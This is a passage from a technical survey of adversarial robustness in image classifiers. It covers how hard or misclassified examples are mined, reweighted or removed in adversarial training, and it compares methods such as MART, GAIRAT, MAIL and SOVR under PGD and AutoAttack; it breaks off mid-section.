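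In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) compared test errors with adversarial errors on an artificial visual task with effectively unlimited training data. Test errors, the kind that mining collects, clustered near the true boundary between the classes, on images that people also find harder. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to valid images removed 90% of them, and those that remained looked like ordinary test errors. Mining could plausibly find the remaining 10%, but it could find the other 90% only if its pool contained inputs that don't occur naturally.

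### What noisy copies reveal

Adding random noise is the simplest way to put such inputs into the pool. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked how much a network's errors on noisy copies reveal about the nearest adversarial example. They started from a flat decision boundary, with all the errors on its far side. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves every pixel value, but only its component at right angles to the boundary matters, and that component also has standard deviation $\sigma$. If a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, its distance from the image is

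$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If a network misclassifies 1% of copies of an image with added noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, there is an error at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far away as that error.

The same arithmetic explains why blind spots can look like rare pockets even when errors fill half of the space. If we scale the noise down until a typical noisy copy is 0.23 from the image, its standard deviation is 0.004, and the boundary is 55 standard deviations away. The chance of crossing it is less than one in $10^{600}$, so a sample of small random changes will in practice never find an error.

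To see whether real networks behave this way, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy versions of each test image, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary, which supports the view that many small effects add up almost linearly. In two-dimensional slices through image space, the errors from noise and from PGD lay in one connected region.

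The formula can still fail for a single image. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", so the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, in a class that had not appeared among the noisy copies. Testing 1,000 noisy copies and finding no mistakes has the same weakness. The error rate is then probably below 0.3%, which at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts a flat boundary at least 0.27 away, but a thin spike of errors could come much closer.

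If a network misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the images made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a clean image, and $\mu$ is below one half, a theorem about Gaussian distributions limits how far away the errors can be. The median distance from the noisy images, though not necessarily the distance from the clean one, to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, whatever the shape of the boundary. Sampling can therefore prove that a network is vulnerable around noisy images, but not that it is safe.

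Mining could in principle use the noisy copies that a network gets wrong, many of which belong to the same region of errors as the adversarial examples, but two problems limit the benefit. First, even a large drop in the error rate moves the boundary only a little. With a flat boundary and $\sigma = 0.1$, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% increases the distance from the image to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.37, and a distance of 0.5 requires fewer than one error in three million copies. Second, the training set runs out of hard examples early. After Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of up to $\sigma = 0.15$, it classified only 77.5% of noisy test images correctly but 99.9% of noisy training images, so the training set had almost no errors left to mine.

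Training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to small attacks in these experiments, though less than adversarial training did. In the 2014 experiment, by contrast, noise training left the error under FGSM at 86% or more. The two results may be compatible, since the 2014 test used digits and allowed changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, large enough that a moderate gain in robustness would not show.

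Ordinary image changes also reveal failures that small-perturbation tests miss. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate on images with severely altered contrast, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. An ImageNet network trained on noise scored 57% on very noisy photographs, but JPEG compression, which makes a barely visible difference, reduced its score on the same photographs to 10%.

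### Valid images that the training data barely cover

Small shifts, rotations and distortions are closer to natural variation than pixel noise is. Rozsa and colleagues also trained one set of networks on all of their million transformed digits, without any selection. Other networks received additional training on adversarial images made against the originals. Some of these images were what they call hard positives, made by enlarging a perturbation beyond the point where the label first flips. Training on an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary moves the boundary only slightly, and they argue that a larger perturbation extends the class further.

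They then measured errors on the ordinary MNIST test set and on 70,000 separate adversarial digits of 14 types:

| Additional training images | Test error | Error on adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94% | 64.2% |
| One million randomly transformed digits | 0.70% | 48.4% |
| FGSM examples | 0.79% | 31.1% |
| Adversarial examples aimed at each of the nine wrong classes | 0.68% | 21.1% |
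| The same with perturbations 5% larger (hard positives) | 0.67% | 14.9% |

Training on the transformed digits lowered ordinary test error almost as much as training on the best adversarial images, but left more than three times as many errors on the adversarial digits. Ordinary test error alone would not have shown this difference. Training on images of intermediate similarity to the originals worked better than training on the most or least similar ones.

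The adversarial digits were made to fool the original networks, so the right-hand column shows only how well the retrained networks resist those existing examples. New attacks on the retrained networks would probably have succeeded more often. The experiment also didn't test hard negative mining, because it didn't select the 2.2% of transformed digits that fooled a network and emphasize them in training.

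Adversarially trained networks have weak points of their own among valid images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, use "blind spot" in a slightly different sense, for an area that the training data cover thinly. An image there is still valid and the network still classifies it correctly, but a small perturbation easily changes the answer. They found such images by replacing each pixel value $x$, on a scale from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white), with

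$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.05$, white stays white and the black background becomes a very dark grey. The researchers then attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, starting from the altered digits. Lower contrast makes any fixed budget larger relative to the digit, so they also counted successes under a budget scaled by $\alpha$.

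| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Accuracy before attack | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, budget $0.3\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The stricter budget matters because most of the apparent effect of scaling alone (second row) disappears under it. The effect of scaling and shifting together remains. This combined change barely alters the picture, but it raised the success rate from under 10% to over 80%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the rate rose from 6.4% to 56% under the stricter budget, while accuracy stayed at 86%.

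Mining by loss would miss nearly all of these digits, because the network classifies them as accurately as the originals. Searching for unusual images would not reliably find them either. Zhang and colleagues used the network's internal features to measure how far each test image lay from its five nearest training images, and the scaled digits had almost the same range of distances as the originals. But within the unaltered CIFAR-10 test set, the attack succeeded more often on images further from the training data. This is consistent with the large gains in robust accuracy that researchers later achieved by adding synthetic images to adversarial training. It also suggests that broad coverage of valid images matters at least as much as finding those the network currently gets wrong.

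### Data collected because a model failed

Some researchers have looked for hard examples well outside the training set. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 real photographs. Its makers downloaded many pictures of ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on them. They discarded every picture that the network classified correctly, or for which it gave the correct class a probability above 15%. The photographs are unmodified and cover 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

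The selection resembles one round of mining on a very large pool. The pool had to be large because ImageNet's own test set would have left some classes with no pictures after the first round of filtering. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the pictures ResNet-50 got wrong also fool models that played no part in the selection, much as adversarial examples transfer between networks.

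Later models classified most of ImageNet-A correctly without adversarial training. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, got 77% right in 2021, and Meta's Perception Encoder got more than 90% right in 2025. Both learned from far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, so broader data can correct natural failures that several models share. These scores don't measure resistance to small perturbations, because ImageNet-A pictures are hard without any alteration and weren't chosen for being close to pictures that the network gets right.

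Training on collected failures has had mixed results. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions either in the usual way or with the aim of fooling a model that answered as they typed. Models trained on the questions written to fool usually did better on other test sets of such questions, but worse on a varied collection of question-answering data from other sources. Because the workers were assigned at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. This is a poor sign for using one model's failures to fix blind spots that may lie near any ordinary input. However, the workers could write any questions they liked, so the study did not test small changes to questions that a model already answered correctly.

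## Experiments that give hard examples more weight in adversarial training

Basic adversarial training counts all the perturbed images equally. From about 2020, researchers brought the idea behind mining into the training loop. Images that the model misclassifies, or that lie close to its decision boundary, count for more:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i w_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

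The weights $w_i$ are larger for harder examples, and the attack supplies the altered images that mining ordinary data can't find.

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argued for unequal weights partly because networks that easily fit every clean training image cannot fit all the perturbed ones. Even after 100 passes through CIFAR-10, the networks misclassified many perturbed training images, and much larger networks did only slightly better. They argued that when a model can't fit every image, training should concentrate on those that determine where the decision boundary lies.

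Second, they argued that loss is a poor measure of hardness during adversarial training. A network trained against the perturbations with the highest loss learns to prevent large losses, so the remaining differences in loss are less useful for identifying which images matter. They therefore measured hardness by how easily an attack succeeds. They classed their method as hard data mining, alongside focal loss and AdaBoost, an older algorithm that trains a series of classifiers on increasingly difficult examples.

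### MART and the images a model already gets wrong

An adversarial example is supposed to turn a right answer into a wrong one, yet adversarial training also perturbs images that the model misclassifies without any attack. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020), found that the loss applied to these images strongly affects the final robustness, while the choice of attack on them hardly matters. Their method, MART, minimises

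$$-\log p_y(x') \;-\; \log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the attacked one, and $p_k$ the probability of class $k$. The first term is the usual loss, and the second penalises confidence in the strongest wrong class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the output probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

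The weight $1-p_y(x)$ is computed from the clean image, as in ordinary mining. It is 0.1 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 0.7 if that probability is 0.3. But the weight multiplies only the KL term, so easy images still count fully in the main loss.

For misclassified images, the KL term draws the outputs for the clean and attacked versions together even though the clean output is wrong. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) argues that this alignment is unnecessary or even harmful.

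### GAIRAT and the number of attack steps

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' method, GAIRAT, counts how many steps of PGD an image withstands. If $\kappa$ is the number of steps at which the model still classifies the image correctly, out of a maximum of $K$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. For an attack with ten steps and $\lambda = 0$, the weights are:

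| Steps withstood | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.99995 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

An image that the model misclassifies from the start thus counts about 22,000 times as much as one it classifies correctly throughout the attack. Training divides the weights by their total in each batch, which leaves these ratios unchanged. A larger $\lambda$ evens out the weights, and an infinite one gives ordinary adversarial training. The weights stay equal for the first 30 of 100 passes through the data because step counts early in training are a poor guide to the final decision boundary.

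On CIFAR-10, with a large convolutional network and perturbations of up to about 8/255, GAIRAT raised robust accuracy from 51.96% to 57.81% under 20-step PGD, and from 51.28% to 55.61% under a stronger version with five random starts of 40 steps each. Clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points. With a smaller network, GAIRAT reduced robust overfitting: it made more errors than ordinary adversarial training on attacked training images but fewer on attacked test images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT did not perform equally well against all other attacks.

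### MAIL and the margin after the attack

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, argued that GAIRAT's step count is unreliable because it can take only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. On one image, they ran PGD for 50 steps without fooling the network, and the attack made no progress after step 14. A variant with momentum and adjustable step sizes fooled the network at step 15. GAIRAT would therefore have treated a vulnerable image as one of the safest.

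Their method, MAIL, uses the difference between two probabilities after the attack:

$$\text{PM} = p_y(x')-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x') \qquad\quad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\text{PM}-\beta)}}$$

A positive PM means the model still classifies the attacked image correctly. The constant $\beta$ is the PM at which the weight is one half, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight changes around that value. For basic adversarial training, Wang and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = -0.5$. An attacked image on the boundary then has a weight of only 0.007, compared with 0.95 for one with a PM of −0.8. This version therefore gives most weight to images that the attack pushes well into a wrong class.

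They also applied MAIL to TRADES, where the weights multiply only the penalty on output changes. These weights are much less extreme, because $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 0$ keep them all between 0.12 and 0.88.

### Results under stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues tested all these methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network. They used 100-step PGD, AutoAttack and the CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The CW attack is designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes above the true class's score, instead of raising the usual loss.

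| Training method | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 84.9% | 48.9% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
| MART | 82.3% | 53.5% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| GAIRAT | 83.2% | 54.8% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| MAIL | 84.5% | 55.3% | 48.9% | 44.2% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 52.7% | 52.3% | 48.1% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.8% | 53.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

GAIRAT led basic adversarial training by 5.9 points under PGD but trailed it by 11.6 points under AutoAttack. MAIL's 6.3-point lead also disappeared under AutoAttack, except in the version that used TRADES.

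MART's apparent advantage in this table is over a weak baseline. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports results under AutoAttack for a similar network: 48.0% with basic adversarial training, 46.9% with MART, 39.6% with MAIL and 37.7% with GAIRAT. MART's gain on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on how well the baseline was trained, while GAIRAT does much worse than the baseline in both experiments.

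### How a reweighted loss can mislead an attack

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) exposed GAIRAT's weakness with a simple change to the attack. The published model had learned from additional images, so they retrained the network on CIFAR-10 alone. When computing the attack, they multiplied the network's scores by 10 before the softmax, which doesn't change the order of the scores or the network's answers. Robust accuracy under PGD with 20 steps fell to 43.9%, compared with the 53.8% that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had reported for the end of training. For basic adversarial training, scaling the scores made the attack weaker.

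The reason lies in how the usual loss directs the attack. If $z_k$ is the score of class $k$, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each wrong class influences the attack in proportion to its probability. Suppose the true class has a score of 0.3, its closest rival has 0.2 and eight other classes have 0. The model is close to a mistake, yet the softmax spreads the probabilities almost evenly. The rival has only 13% of the wrong classes' total probability, so the attack mostly pushes towards classes that are less likely to win. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the rival's share to 48%. Because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, the attack depends on these shares rather than on the gradient's overall size.

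This is a form of gradient masking, in which misclassified inputs exist nearby but the gradient does not reliably point toward them. Longer attacks may not reveal the problem, because they still rely on the gradient. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 small PGD steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

As another check, *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) tested larger networks with Square, an attack that uses no gradients. It tries random changes and observes only the network's outputs. Basic adversarial training had an accuracy of 54.5% under PGD and 60.1% under Square. This is the expected order, because PGD has more information about the model and should normally succeed more often. GAIRAT showed the reverse, with 57.1% under PGD and 52.0% under Square.

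*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* evaluates its model with the complete AutoAttack ensemble on the full test set. It reports that Square, the attack in the ensemble that doesn't use gradients, succeeds on no examples that the gradient attacks missed. This is some evidence that the model's robustness doesn't come from masked gradients.

### Why larger weights leave small margins

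Kanai and colleagues looked for the cause in the margin between the true score and the highest wrong score. An attacked image cannot change the answer if the clean image satisfies

$$z_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}z_k(x) \;\ge\; \Big(\max_k L_k+L_y\Big)\epsilon$$

where $L_k$ limits how much the score of class $k$ can change per unit change in the input. Robustness therefore needs either large margins or scores that change slowly.

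After basic adversarial training, the attacked training images formed two groups, an easy one with large margins and a difficult one with margins near zero. After GAIRAT, MAIL or MART, there was only one group, near zero. The extra weight had left the difficult images near the decision boundary and let the easy ones move towards it, so a stronger attack could change the model's answer on the easy ones too.

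A simplified model may explain why weighting examples has so little effect. Kanai and colleagues had training change the scores of a single image directly, starting from zero, and tracked the margin over time $t$. With $K$ classes and a weight $w$, the usual loss eventually produces a margin of about $\log(Kwt)$. The weight is inside the logarithm, so multiplying it by 10 adds only 2.3 to the margin. Reweighted linear models showed the same small shift.

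They compared this with the one-versus-rest loss, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{OVR}} = \log\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

The one-versus-rest loss pushes the true score up and each wrong score down independently. Each score moves by about $\log(wt)$, which gives a margin of about $2\log(wt)$. For ten classes at $t = 1000$, the usual loss gives a margin of 9.2, or 11.5 with ten times the weight, while the one-versus-rest loss gives 13.8 with no extra weight. As training continues, the ratio of the one-versus-rest margin to the usual margin tends to 2, whatever the weights.

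This model is greatly simplified, since a real network shares its weights among all images. But in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the measured ratio was 1.87, close to the prediction. Larger scores alone would not help, as the face detector with doubled weights showed, so Kanai and colleagues also estimated how quickly the scores change near each image. By this estimate, fewer images failed the safety condition with their method than with basic adversarial training.

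Their method, called SOVR, switches losses according to hardness. In each batch, it applies the one-versus-rest loss to the images with the smallest margins and the usual loss to the rest. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, the hard group was 40% of the batch. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack, where SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, large network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
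|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| MART | 46.9% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| SOVR | 49.4% | 53.1% | 48.5% | 24.3% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 23.2% |
| SOVR with TRADES | 49.8% | 53.3% | 49.9% | 24.6% |

SOVR gained between 0.6 and 2.9 points over basic adversarial training. When Kanai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to the training data, SOVR still gained 1.6 points, from 59.3% to 60.9%.

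Selecting hard images helped. Using the one-versus-rest loss on every image enlarged the margins further, but it also widened the gap between training and test robust accuracy and gave lower AutoAttack accuracy than the 40% rule. Emphasizing hard examples can therefore improve robustness, provided the loss enlarges their margins and training doesn't neglect the other examples.

### Weights based on vulnerability

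Fakorede and colleagues combined two signs of vulnerability, low confidence on the clean image and a large change in the output under attack:

$$w = \alpha\,e^{-\gamma\,p_y(x)}\;\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+\beta$$

The constant $\beta$ gives easy examples a minimum weight. With $\gamma = 10$, the setting for basic adversarial training, lowering the clean probability from 0.9 to 0.3 multiplies the exponential factor by about 400.

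They also tested each factor alone, which gives the most direct test of mining's own criterion in this setting. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the results were:

| Weight | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all images | 51.6% | 47.9% |
| Low confidence on the clean image | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Large change under attack | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| Both combined | 56.4% | 48.2% |

Giving more weight to images that are hard before any attack raised accuracy under PGD by 2.9 points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points. A possible reason is the finding by Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, that the examples that contribute mainly to accuracy differ from those that contribute mainly to robustness.

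The combined weight avoided the loss under AutoAttack but brought almost no gain. Across four datasets and two networks, its AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 0.03 points below that of basic adversarial training to 0.36 points above it. Under PGD, by contrast, it gained 4.8 points with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The same kind of weighting raised the accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack by 1.4 to 4.4 points. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 improved from 48.3% to 51.0%, and the larger network from 53.1% to 54.6%. But the weighted version also penalized output changes more strongly overall. For ResNet-18, plain TRADES multiplied this penalty by 4. The weighted version multiplied it by 5 and by a weight of at least 1.6, so the factor was at least 8 for every image once the weighting began. Clean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.0%, as expected from a stronger penalty, which may also explain part of the gain in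 robustness.

MAIL with TRADES doesn't have this problem, because its weights average 1. Its gain over TRADES was 2.5 points with the small network but only 0.5 with the large one. These results suggest that weighting is safer when it applies to the penalty for changing the answer and not to the loss on clean images, probably because easy images then keep enough influence to maintain their margins. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) supports this design by deriving an upper bound on the error under attack that leads to a larger penalty for vulnerable examples. It also reports gains in clean and robust accuracy.

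### Weights found by optimization

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, derived the weights from the training objective instead of choosing a formula by intuition. An opponent first perturbs the images, then chooses the weights that maximize the total loss minus a penalty for departing from equal weights. These weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/r}$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on attacked image $i$ and $r$ is the strength of the penalty. Fidon and colleagues used the same exponential rule for ordinary training images. For the face detector's attacked images A and B, which had losses of 2.13 and 5.50, B would count 29 times as much as A with $r = 1$, but only 1.4 times as much with $r = 10$.

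Sow and colleagues proved that, under standard smoothness assumptions, their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient of such an objective is zero. This guarantees that training settles down, but not that the resulting network is robust to attack. On CIFAR-10, one version of their method, DONE, reached 57.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.3% for basic adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 45.6% and 45.2%. That difference is too small to be convincing, since five runs of basic adversarial training by Wang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best gains under AutoAttack were larger on SVHN, at 2.9 points, and on STL-10, another set of photographs, at 2.0 points, but there was no gain on traffic signs.

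Methods that learn the weights during training can also give misleading results. One such method in the comparison, WMMR (2021), matched basic adversarial training under PGD, with 49.5% accuracy, but reached only 40.9% under AutoAttack.

### The classes with the lowest robust accuracy

Adversarial training protects some classes much better than others. Fakorede and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which an ordinary network classified 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly, while an adversarially trained network under PGD attack classified 17% of cats and 59% of ships correctly. Reweighting could be useful even if it leaves average accuracy unchanged, because attackers can choose which images to target.

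Sow and colleagues measured robust accuracy on the weakest 30% of classes, three of the ten in CIFAR-10. In a second experiment, they made some classes rarer than others in the training data.

| Training method | Weakest classes, equal class sizes | Weakest classes, unequal class sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| MAIL | 37.3% | 9.8% |
| GAIRAT | 37.5% | 16.9% |
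| DONE | 40.1% | 17.2% |

All these figures come from PGD with 20 steps, which overstates the robustness of reweighted models. Averaged over all classes, DONE's accuracy was 12.1 points lower under the stronger AutoAttack than under PGD, while that of basic adversarial training was only 4.1 points lower. If the weakest classes lost as much as the average, DONE's 11.8-point advantage on them with equal class sizes would shrink to about 4 points. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size needs to be measured with AutoAttack.

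More recent work often weights examples by class instead of individually. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several such methods. DAFA gives each class its own loss weight and perturbation budget to shift robustness between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Fair-ARD gives more weight to vulnerable classes when training a small network to imitate a larger, robust one (distillation).

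*FERD* (2025) also uses distillation, but without the original training data, so a generator makes the images. FERD attacks these images with 20 steps of PGD, averages the larger network's margins for each class, and generates more images of the classes with the smallest margins. The weak classes therefore get new images as well as more weight, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL can only give more weight to images already in the dataset.

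## Experiments that remove or soften hard examples in adversarial training

Giving hard examples extra weight has done little for robustness, so several research groups have instead removed these examples from adversarial training or softened their labels. Most of this work grew out of attempts to explain robust overfitting.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) report a typical case of robust overfitting in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, with a budget of 8/255. The network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.99% at its best and 42.08% at the end of training. The fall usually begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Yu and colleagues credit this observation to Leslie Rice and colleagues, who also found in 2020 that the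 usual remedies for overfitting worked no better than early stopping. Early stopping keeps the weights that performed best on separate validation images.

Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising during this period, so the network must be learning something about them that does not carry over to new images. Researchers disagree about which training images cause this.

### A difficulty score for every image

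The loss that mining uses changes as training goes on, but Liu and colleagues wanted a score that stays fixed. They averaged each image's loss under attack over the whole of training, $\bar L(x)$, and compared it with that of a randomly chosen training image $\tilde x$:

$$d(x) = P\big(\bar L(x) < \bar L(\tilde x)\big) + \tfrac12\,P\big(\bar L(x) = \bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

The score is close to 0 for the hardest images and close to 1 for the easiest. A score of 0.1 means that a tenth of the images had a higher average loss.

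Liu and colleagues tested how much the score depends on the training run. Changing the network or the length of training shifted an image's score by less than 0.04 on average. Using clean images instead of PGD-perturbed ones shifted it by 0.17, compared with about 0.33 for two unrelated rankings. Hardness on clean images, which mining measures, is therefore only a partial guide to hardness under attack.

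The images ranked easiest in each CIFAR-10 class look much alike. Those ranked hardest vary far more, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled.

### Training on only easy or only hard images

Liu and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each class, choosing either the easiest, the hardest or a random selection. In adversarial training with PGD, the random images produced robust overfitting but the easiest did not. Training on the hardest images failed, with robust test accuracy staying near the 10% expected from guessing. Networks trained on the hardest images with ordinary or FGSM training still reached useful test accuracy, and the choice of images made much less difference with these methods.

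In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a larger network and several budgets. They ranked images by how often the network misclassified the clean version during training. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, an efficient attack that adapts its random starting points to the model.

| Training | Easiest 10,000: clean | Easiest 10,000: robust | Hardest 10,000: clean | Hardest 10,000: robust |
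|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

For ordinary training, the hardest images were almost as good as the easiest. In adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8/255, they produced a network that was less accurate under attack than random guessing. Lee and colleagues did not balance the classes, so their hardest images contain too many animals and too few vehicles. This imbalance can't be the main reason for the failure, because Liu and colleagues balanced the classes and got the same result.

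Poor optimization doesn't explain the low robust test accuracy either. Liu and colleagues tried smaller learning rates and Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Some of these networks fitted the hard images better, but their robust test accuracy stayed near chance. Training for 600 passes over the training data only widened the gap between training and test accuracy.

Training only on hard images is an extreme case, and a less extreme experiment gave a different result. Liu and colleagues started with the easiest 10,000 images and added harder ones in steps until they had all 50,000. With early stopping, the networks improved as the training set grew, even when the hardest images were added at the end. Without early stopping, the larger sets were not always better. Hard images can therefore contribute to robustness if training stops before the network fits them too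 closely.

### The images a network learns last

Liu and colleagues divided the full training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked the average loss of four of them during normal adversarial training, to see when each kind of image matters. The loss on the easiest group fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the harder groups, while the robust test error rose.

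Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in accuracy. After the learning-rate cut at pass 100, robust training accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest images and stayed the same on the 10,000 easiest, while robust test accuracy dropped rapidly. The rise and the drop were both larger with larger budgets.

The timing suggests that fitting hard images causes robust overfitting, but doesn't prove it. The learning-rate cut changes how the network fits every image, so it could lead to both the fitting of hard images and robust overfitting without one causing the other.

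Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, using a linear classifier with the logistic loss and an $L_2$ budget. If the training data are separable even under attack, adversarial training converges to the same maximum-margin direction as ordinary training, because the attack lowers every margin by the same amount, $\epsilon\|w\|$, and leaves the maximum-margin boundary unchanged. In this case, the direction depends only on which examples the classifier trains on.

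In their model, the two classes lie on opposite sides of the origin along a direction $\eta$, at an average distance $r$, with random noise around these centres. Examples with a small $r$ are hard because the classes overlap more. If the classifier trains on examples with distance $r_l$, its error under attack on test examples with distance $r_k$ is

$$P\big(Z > r_k\,g(r_l)-\epsilon\big)$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and $g(r_l)$ measures how closely the learned weights align with $\eta$, where 1 is perfect alignment. Easier training examples give a higher $g$.

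Suppose the test examples have $r_k = 2$, and training gives $g = 0.9$ on easy examples and 0.6 on hard ones. Without an attack, the error rates are 3.6% and 11.5%. With $\epsilon = 1$ they are 21.2% and 42.1%, so the difference grows from 8 percentage points to 21. This agrees with the experiments, where hard images did little damage in ordinary training and a great deal in adversarial training. But the theorem compares training on one kind of example with training on another, so it doesn't cover the usual case, in which hard examples are added to easy ones.

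For more general models, Liu and colleagues studied the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. A model with a large constant can be easier to attack. They proved that a model that fits its attacked training data well must have a constant above a certain bound. This bound rises with the attack budget, the closeness of the fit and label uncertainty, the theorem's measure of difficulty.

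Computing the constant exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they estimated an upper limit on it. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the estimate was about 145,000 after training on the easiest 10,000 images, 936,000 on random ones and 5.7 million on the hardest. The order is as predicted, but an upper limit can be far above the true value. Scaling up all the network's scores also raises the constant without moving the decision boundary, which may explain part of the difference.

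### Dropping the hardest images

Removing images from the full training set tests their effect more directly. Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images:

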